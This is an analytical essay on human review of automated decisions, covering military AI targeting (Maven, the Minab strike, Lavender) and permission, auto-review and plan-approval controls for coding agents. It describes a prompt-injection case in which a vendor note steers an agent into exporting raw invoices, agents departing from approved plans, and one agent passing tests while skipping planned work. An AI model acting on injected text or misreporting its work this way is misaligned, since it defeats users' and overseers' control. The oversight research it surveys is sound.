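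Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey found a more complicated pattern in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2022). Participants searched X-ray images of luggage, with either nine or four and a half seconds for each. Some worked alone, while others had an aid that was either highly reliable or less so. In one experiment, those with an aid saw its advice before inspecting the image, and time pressure made decisions worse with or without an aid. In the other, they saw the advice after inspecting the image, and time pressure made decisions worse only for people working alone.

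In both experiments, participants using the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. They relied on it too little, since departing from its advice did more harm than good on balance. They still relied on it too little when they had less time.

People's knowledge of AI also affects how much they trust it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an aircraft identification task. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly too suspicious of it, those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Something similar may happen within a single exercise. One DASH-3 participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, was sceptical at first but came to trust the tools after seeing outputs she called "about 80% solutions".

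These were simple tasks, and most of the participants were not soldiers choosing whom to attack. But the luggage experiments suggest a quick precaution. A commander could spend her first minute deciding roughly what she would do before looking at the software's recommendation. If the two differ, she can spend the rest of her time examining the differences.

Whether an overly suspicious reviewer does harm depends on whether other plans are available. Suppose she reviews 100 plans, of which three are bad. She rejects two of the bad plans and ten good ones, so ten of her twelve rejections are mistakes. If she has hundreds of other options, those mistakes hardly matter, and she has prevented two failures. If each plan is the only timely response to an incoming missile, they could do far more harm.

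### Maven and the campaign against Iran

Targeting is harder to review than planning. A headquarters carries out only a few of its possible plans, but it may strike nearly every target on an approved list, so it can kill people by striking a target nobody checked.

The main American system is Palantir's Maven Smart System. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that it combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program. It can suggest targets, help rank them and compare the fuel and munitions each strike would need, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude summarise documents for it.

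The U.S. military first publicly linked Maven to individual strikes in 2024, when an official at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, described its use in attacks in Iraq. According to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty from those strikes.

Maven had a much larger role in the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior officials said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites reports that the system suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day and that U.S. forces hit more than 3,000 in the first days.

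Nobody has published how many people reviewed those targets. If 20 people had each worked 12 hours on the first 1,000, they would have had about 14 minutes per target. That is far more than 0.6 seconds, but whether it was enough depends on what information they could see.

### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the campaign, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 people killed, the vast majority of them children. Other counts reach 175 or more.

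The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. By 2026 it had its own walls, entrance and playground. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but it was not linked to the official target database, according to the Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the database entry. The New York Times reported that the images they used were seven years old.

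Accounts differ on AI's part in the Minab school strike. In March, former officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that human analysts were to blame. They said the compound was probably on a list that analysts had built over decades, whereas the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon inquiry. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarizes that report, in which officials familiar with the inquiry blamed outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

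Both accounts could be right. Analysts could have put the compound on a list years ago, and Maven could then have drawn on that list and recommended it. The evidence is stronger on some points than on others:

| Question | Answer so far | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did U.S. forces use AI to help choose targets in Iran? | Yes | Statements by senior officials |
| Did a U.S. missile hit the school? | Almost certainly | Officials' accounts to the press, and a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school |
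| Was the intelligence out of date? | Very probably | Several press reports on the inquiry |
| Did Maven recommend the site? | Reportedly | Bloomberg's account of an unreleased inquiry |
| Did a person make the final decision? | Probably | The retired general David Petraeus believes so, but the military has released no record |
| Would people have caught the error without AI? | Unknown | They had missed it for years, but faster targeting may have cost them another chance |

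The official replies have added little. ProPublica reports that President Trump told reporters on 7 March, without giving evidence, that the strike was "done by Iran". The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the matter was under investigation and that "we never target civilians", while Central Command declined to comment, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By June, the United States had gone no further than saying that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby base. The inquiry was still unpublished in late October. A UN mission has found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

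In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Rebecca Crootof (2026) argues that the Pentagon is responsible, whatever the software did. Crootof compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians. These cases show that mistaken strikes can happen without new technology. Speed can still increase the harm, because a military that approves ten times as many targets with the same error rate will make ten times as many mistakes.

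More review time might not have saved the school, because a reviewer could have studied a seven-year-old photograph all day and found nothing wrong. Extra time would have helped only if she had used it to ask for newer evidence. With a current photograph, she could have noticed a playground in 14 minutes. The military has an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone used it here.

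The 2019 analyst had the most relevant knowledge but no influence over the decision. Unlike the well-informed subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model, the analyst never got the message to a superior, so part of the real authority lay in an old database entry that nobody was defending.

Software could help with this problem. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). An automatic comparison with public maps could flag a school for a person to examine. If it flagged 50 of 1,000 targets, the same 20 reviewers could spend nearly five hours on each. They would have no time left for the other 950, so safety would depend on how well the check finds errors. A check that relied on the same database would be nearly useless.

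Maven's reliability is unclear. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, first reported in 2024, showing that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's rate fell below 30%. The software has probably improved since, but identifying an object in a picture is a different task from noticing that a building's use has changed.

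### Twenty seconds and twenty civilians in Gaza

The best-known allegation of very short reviews concerns Israel's campaign in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. The officers said they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

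If those figures are right, one officer would have needed about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days, to review all 37,000 names. Thirty officers could have spent ten minutes on each name in the same 26 days. The short reviews would then have been a choice about staffing and standards, which the software made possible but didn't require. Twenty seconds is enough to confirm that a voice or face belongs to a man, but not to find most of the roughly 3,700 people the system had wrongly marked.

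The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. The claim that reviews took 20 seconds rests on anonymous testimony that the military disputes.

Abraham's sources also said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed strikes that might kill up to 15 or 20 civilians when the target was a junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. The evidence for delegated thresholds is stronger than the evidence for the short reviews. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes endangering up to 20 civilians each. Before that, officers usually faced lower limits or needed a superior's approval for such risks. The military acknowledged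 that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack of 7 October but said its forces had followed the law.

This predelegation limited how many civilians each strike could endanger, but that didn't limit the total. The newspaper also described a daily limit of 500 endangered civilians, which would have allowed only 25 strikes at the maximum risk. The army removed it after two days. After that, the total depended on how many targets lower-ranking officers could approve, and any system that supplied targets faster would have raised it.

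The number also depends on somebody's estimate. An officer who expects 18 civilians in a building can approve the strike himself, but if he expects 23, he must ask a superior. Whoever estimates how many people are inside can therefore decide whether the senior commander hears about the case.

### What a human approval should require

Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. Congress knows little about current practice. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS that he couldn't say whether a person always approves a strike and that he was "not looking for detail like that" (*House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*).

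The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't define the phrase, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complains in its coalition letter, *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026). ARI asks Congress to require that a person approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". That is the right aim, but it would be easier to enforce if the military had to record the number of targets, the number of reviewers and the hours they worked. Anyone could then calculate the average review time per target, which would at least expose approvals that took a few seconds.

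Three members of the House introduced a more specific proposal in July. It would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The Office of Rep. Don Beyer's *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) would keep this requirement in place for five years and would also make the Pentagon identify each person responsible for authorising, supervising or ending an attack.

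A second source would guard against a target that software had invented. It might not have helped at Minab, where the misleading evidence was an old database entry and old photographs, which could have misled people without AI. A commander could have checked Maven's recommendation against both and found that they supported it. The rule would protect more people if it also required the second source to be recent and independent of the data the software had used.

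## Approving the plans of software agents

Checking targets was the job of the analysts who did it for the Iran campaign, whereas a programmer usually supervises an AI agent alone, in the middle of other work, and may have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. An agent here is a language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files, browse the web or send messages. Two well-known coding agents are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

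### Five ways to supervise an agent

| Arrangement | What the person decides | What somebody decided earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt before each action | Whether this one command may run | The company chose which actions need a prompt and what the prompt shows |
| Approval of a whole plan | Whether the approach is acceptable | The agent wrote the plan, usually without a rival beside it |
| Standing permission | Whether a class of actions may run from now on | The company defined the classes |
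| Automatic reviewer | Whether to use it, and perhaps a few extra rules | The company built the reviewer and wrote its policy |
| Interruption during the run | When to step in, and what to change | The company chose what appears on the screen, and earlier permissions determine how much the agent can do before anyone looks |

When a software agent asks for permission before acting, the user is in the position of the commander who told her captain to wait for her order. A user who grants a standing permission has approved a plan in advance, and one who relies on an automatic reviewer has delegated approval to a machine in advance.

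The defaults matter because many people never change them. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex starts with network access off and works in a sandbox, a restricted area that usually covers only the current project. When Codex needs to go beyond these limits, the user can approve the action once or approve that type of action for the session, according to OpenAI's *running codex safely*. Even a user who approves nothing in advance has accepted OpenAI's decision about what Codex may do without asking.

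Some defaults are hard to see. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents in May and June. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even when set to "Needs approval", and the only way to prevent this was to block the email tool entirely. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions at all. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, let them grant access to a folder but not revoke it within the same session.

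Automatic reviewers, the newest of the five, use a second AI model to approve or refuse each risky request. Anthropic made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, so users who don't change the setting now delegate most approvals. If the reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the person, much as a market halt returns decisions to human traders when prices fall.

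OpenAI calls its version "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox's formal limits stay the same. But the user no longer judges each request to exceed those limits, so the real authority over those requests has moved to whoever wrote the reviewer's policy.

### How often people say yes

Both companies have published figures on how people use these controls. Most of Anthropic's figures come from two of its reports, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

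| Behaviour in Claude Code | Figure | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Users approve a prompt for a single action | 97% of prompts | August |
| Users reject a plan | 39% of plans | August |
| Users have written a standing rule for shell commands | 49.5% of active command-line users | August |
| Users start with permission checks switched off | 25% of interactive sessions | August |
| Users approve everything automatically | About 20% of sessions for new users, over 40% by their 750th session | February |
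| Users interrupt the agent | 5% of turns for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | February |

The standing rules are often very broad. In the August figures, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that among OpenAI's own staff, a sizable minority had allowed every command beginning with "python", and one person had given Codex permission to start a second copy of itself with no checks.

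People write such rules because the prompts are tiresome and often uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run "setup.py" authorises whatever the script contains.

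An automatic reviewer removes most of the prompts asking a person for approval. In OpenAI's illustration from internal use, 720 of 10,000 Codex actions needed to leave the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer route four times and stopped to ask a person three times. With manual approval, it would have stopped to ask 720 times.

The interruption figures are harder to interpret. Anthropic thinks experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong, and some probably have. But a user may also interrupt because the agent is slow or doing too much, which accounted for 17% of interruptions. The rate would also rise if experienced users gave the agent harder work. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers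 and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. According to a later summary of those interviews, developers seldom watched the agent work.

### What a 97% approval rate can't show

Two users could each receive 1,000 prompts, 30 of them for dangerous commands, and both approve 97%. One might read every prompt and refuse exactly those 30, while the other reads nothing and refuses 30 at random, of which about one is dangerous. As with a commander's refusals, the rate depends on how good the requests were as well as on how carefully the person read them.

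The 39% rejection rate for plans has the same problem. It suggests that people engage more with plans than with single commands, but a user may reject a plan just to change its wording, and the plans may also be worse than the commands.

Measuring attention requires planting requests whose right answer is known, then counting how many bad ones people approve and how many good ones they refuse. Anthropic measured the first of these with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

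Keeping the person as a second check would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught six of the 116 it missed.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose database is at stake. But a 75-point gap is too large for that alone to explain. Simon Willison, a software developer who follows these tools closely, accepts that people stop paying attention but points out that 11% of the dangerous actions still got through. If an agent tried one dangerous command a week, about six a year would get past the reviewer, and about 45 would get past the testers.

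Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker because it covers only sessions that the company's safety system had flagged, and because users chose their own mode, perhaps keeping manual approval for riskier work. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer.

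Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of mistake in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the tool is allowed, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

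Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe, with one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
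| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly went with fewer unsafe approvals. The difference between the last two rows could be chance, as Hossain and colleagues acknowledge.

Better prompts also lead reviewers to refuse more safe requests and take longer, which matters more when most requests are safe. If only ten requests in 1,000 were unsafe and the rates stayed the same, reviewers with the short description would approve five or six of the ten and refuse 82 safe requests. With the fullest prompt, they would approve two or three of the ten, refuse 140 safe requests and spend nearly five hours longer. The fullest prompt is therefore a poor choice for routine file edits but a very good one for payments.

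Planted errors are a better test of how carefully people check than asking them. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers an agent that sometimes delivered code with a fault that passed the automatic tests. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such faults. When they missed one, they still usually rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a better guide. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone on the repair itself. An employer could recheck work that was reviewed very quickly, but a long review doesn't prove that the programmer was careful.

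### Does reviewing a plan improve it?

Approving a plan moves the decision earlier, when changing course is easy, and replaces hundreds of small questions with one large one. The best-known experiment on whether people answer that large question well is *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), in which 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, setting an alarm and planning a trip to Japan. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or correct each step as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and some could do neither.

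Letting people edit the plans made them slightly worse on average. In the alarm task, the original plan was correct, and people who could edit it got the right result about 79% of the time, compared with 92% for those who couldn't. In a currency task, the original plan combined two transactions into one step and always failed if left unedited. Only about one in nine people who could edit it got the right result. Overall, the agent reached the right result in 54% of cases with no human involvement and 56% with both kinds of involvement, not a significant difference.

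Checking the steps helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was good, but the agent tended to pick the wrong itinerary while carrying it out, a mistake that more careful planning could not have caught. Stepwise control raised the success rate from 6% to 23% among people who couldn't edit the plan.

Participants also trusted plans too easily. Three of the six plans had flaws, and between 79% and 97% of people who saw the flawed ones unedited said they trusted them to give a correct outcome. The experimenters overstated the problem somewhat by counting any trust in an imperfect plan as a mistake. Unlike the currency plan, the imperfect credit card plan was reasonable to trust, because the agent got that task right 78% of the time with it.

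The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is very old by now, and current agents write much better plans. Careless editing therefore does more harm, and the remaining errors are harder to find.

*Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) tested a more modern version of plan review with 16 developers using Claude Code or Codex. Its tool marks the assumptions in a plan, shows the evidence for each one and lets the developer comment directly on the plan. Reviewing and revising took 18 minutes on average, compared with 8 in the agents' ordinary plan modes. With the tool, developers asked for more tests, corrected more of the planned behaviour and felt readier to let the agent go ahead. But they did no better on a three-question quiz about the plan and the code. With so few participants and questions, the quiz could easily have missed a modest improvement, so it remains unclear whether the developers' extra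 confidence was justified.

Felder and colleagues then let the agents carry out all 32 accepted plans. The agents followed 31 of the 33 specific requests that developers had added with the new tool, and 11 of the 18 added with the ordinary plan modes. One agent passed every test of the required behaviour even though it left out the web and mobile changes in its plan. A person who approves a plan therefore needs a way to check whether the agent followed it.

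It may help if an agent asks for approval again partway through a task, because a user who finds a mistake at step four doesn't have to undo steps five to twenty. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people in which confirming an agent's work at intermediate points cut the time to finish a task by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it.

### Drexler's open agencies

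In an ordinary plan mode, the same agent writes the plan and carries it out, and the user usually sees one plan at a time. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, proposes dividing this work among separate AI systems, in what he calls an open agency. If a company wanted to build a factory, it would go roughly like this:

1. People state the goal, the budget and any limits.
2. Several AI models propose different plans.
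3. Other systems criticise and compare the plans, for example on cost, safety and law.
4. People choose a plan with the help of those criticisms.
5. Specialised agents carry it out in small steps, each with its own budget and schedule.
6. Independent monitors report on progress, and people revise the plan.

The company rejects most of the plans, so nobody has much stake in any one of them. The plans must also be written down, because other systems have to act on them, and Drexler suggests rejecting any that are poorly explained. He contrasts this with a single powerful agent that does not disclose its goals and plans. He argues that imperfect systems are safer when each has a narrow job and others check its work.

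Drexler allows that one very capable model could fill several of the roles he describes. That would weaken the checking, because a model that missed the flood risk when it proposed a building site may miss it again when it reviews the proposal. His scheme depends on the critics being independent of the planners and of each other, which is difficult to arrange when a few companies supply most of the models.

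The fourth step is also the slowest. Comparing every pair among ten plans takes 45 comparisons, or nearly four hours at five minutes each. A hundred plans would take 4,950 comparisons and more than 400 hours. A knockout, in which each loser drops out, needs only 99 comparisons, but that still takes a full working day. The models could produce another hundred plans in a morning.

So the critics have to draw up a shortlist. With three finalists, a manager can make every comparison in fifteen minutes. But much of the real authority then lies in the critics' standards, just as it lay in the scoring formula when software ranked military plans.

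She can get some of that authority back by choosing between consequences before she chooses between plans. The critics might report that the hundred plans differ mainly in whether the factory opens a year earlier or keeps 200 local jobs. She is well placed to answer that single question, and her answer may eliminate half the plans for a reason she understands. She can also test the critics by adding a plan she knows to be good and another with a serious hidden flaw, then checking which ones the critics pass on to her.

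### Slow plans and fast work

Some would reply that the important plans needn't be fast. Drexler says his model fits long projects, such as building a factory or developing a drug, and that a single agent may be enough for tasks with fast decision cycles, such as driving. If a drug trial takes three years, spending another week choosing its design makes it 0.6% longer. The agents can then do the statistics in seconds while people take their time deciding what to test.

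It is a good reply for any project whose deadline comes from outside the software. An agent waiting for an answer is not an emergency, and leaving it idle overnight usually does little harm. A manager who feels rushed can work out how late she can decide and still be useful, and will often find that she has days.

The reply gets weaker as the work speeds up. When a software project took six months, a week of review was easy to accept. If agents can finish the project in two days, that week makes up most of the schedule, and a firm whose competitor skips the review will be tempted to skip it too.

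Small, fast actions can also add up to an important decision that nobody made. In the invoice example, the user chose the plan (send totals only), and the agent departed from it through steps that each looked harmless. A slow, careful choice at the start protects the user only if the agent must get approval before doing anything the plan didn't cover. Felder and colleagues recommend asking for a new approval whenever a plan's scope, assumptions or evidence change.

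### Sorting one agent's actions

An online shop wants an agent to move its customer records to a new database and tell customers about the change. The job takes 400 actions. Before it starts, the owner sorts them by whether the shop could undo them and how much harm a mistake would do:

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversible** | 380 actions, such as writing and testing the transfer program in a sandbox. *Run without asking.* | 17 actions, such as switching the live shop to the new database. *Approve once, in the plan, with a tested way to switch back, and watch the run.* |
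| **Irreversible** | One test email to a colleague. *Standing permission, for staff addresses only, until the job ends.* | Emailing 40,000 customers and deleting the old database. *Stop and ask each time, showing the full effect.* |

Three irreversible actions in 400 is a realistic number. Anthropic estimated in February that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, although Claude classified the actions.

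If the owner took 16 seconds to answer a prompt for every action, she would spend an hour and three-quarters clicking, and she would give the deletion no more time than a test file. If she instead spent 18 minutes on the plan and ten minutes on each of the two dangerous actions, she would finish in 38 minutes.

She can also make the dangerous actions safer. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, dry runs and recycle bins to final actions. The shop could keep the old database for 30 days before deleting it, which should be long enough for someone to notice any missing records. It could send the email to 100 customers first, so that a broken link reaches 100 people instead of 40,000.

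The owner should judge how severe an action's harm would be separately from whether it could be undone. Anthropic's scale for grading harm combines the two, running from 0, for something like overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible damage to a whole company. She can't tell from a single score whether an action needs a backup or a second look.

She should also sort the actions by type herself, because an agent that labels its own actions determines which ones she sees. The software should ask her about anything she didn't list. A label can also go out of date during the job. Giving a contractor access to the test database is harmless while it holds invented names, and she can withdraw the access at any time. But once the agent has copied real customers' details into the database, the contractor may read them before she withdraws access. The software therefore has to check what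 the database contains each time it applies the label.
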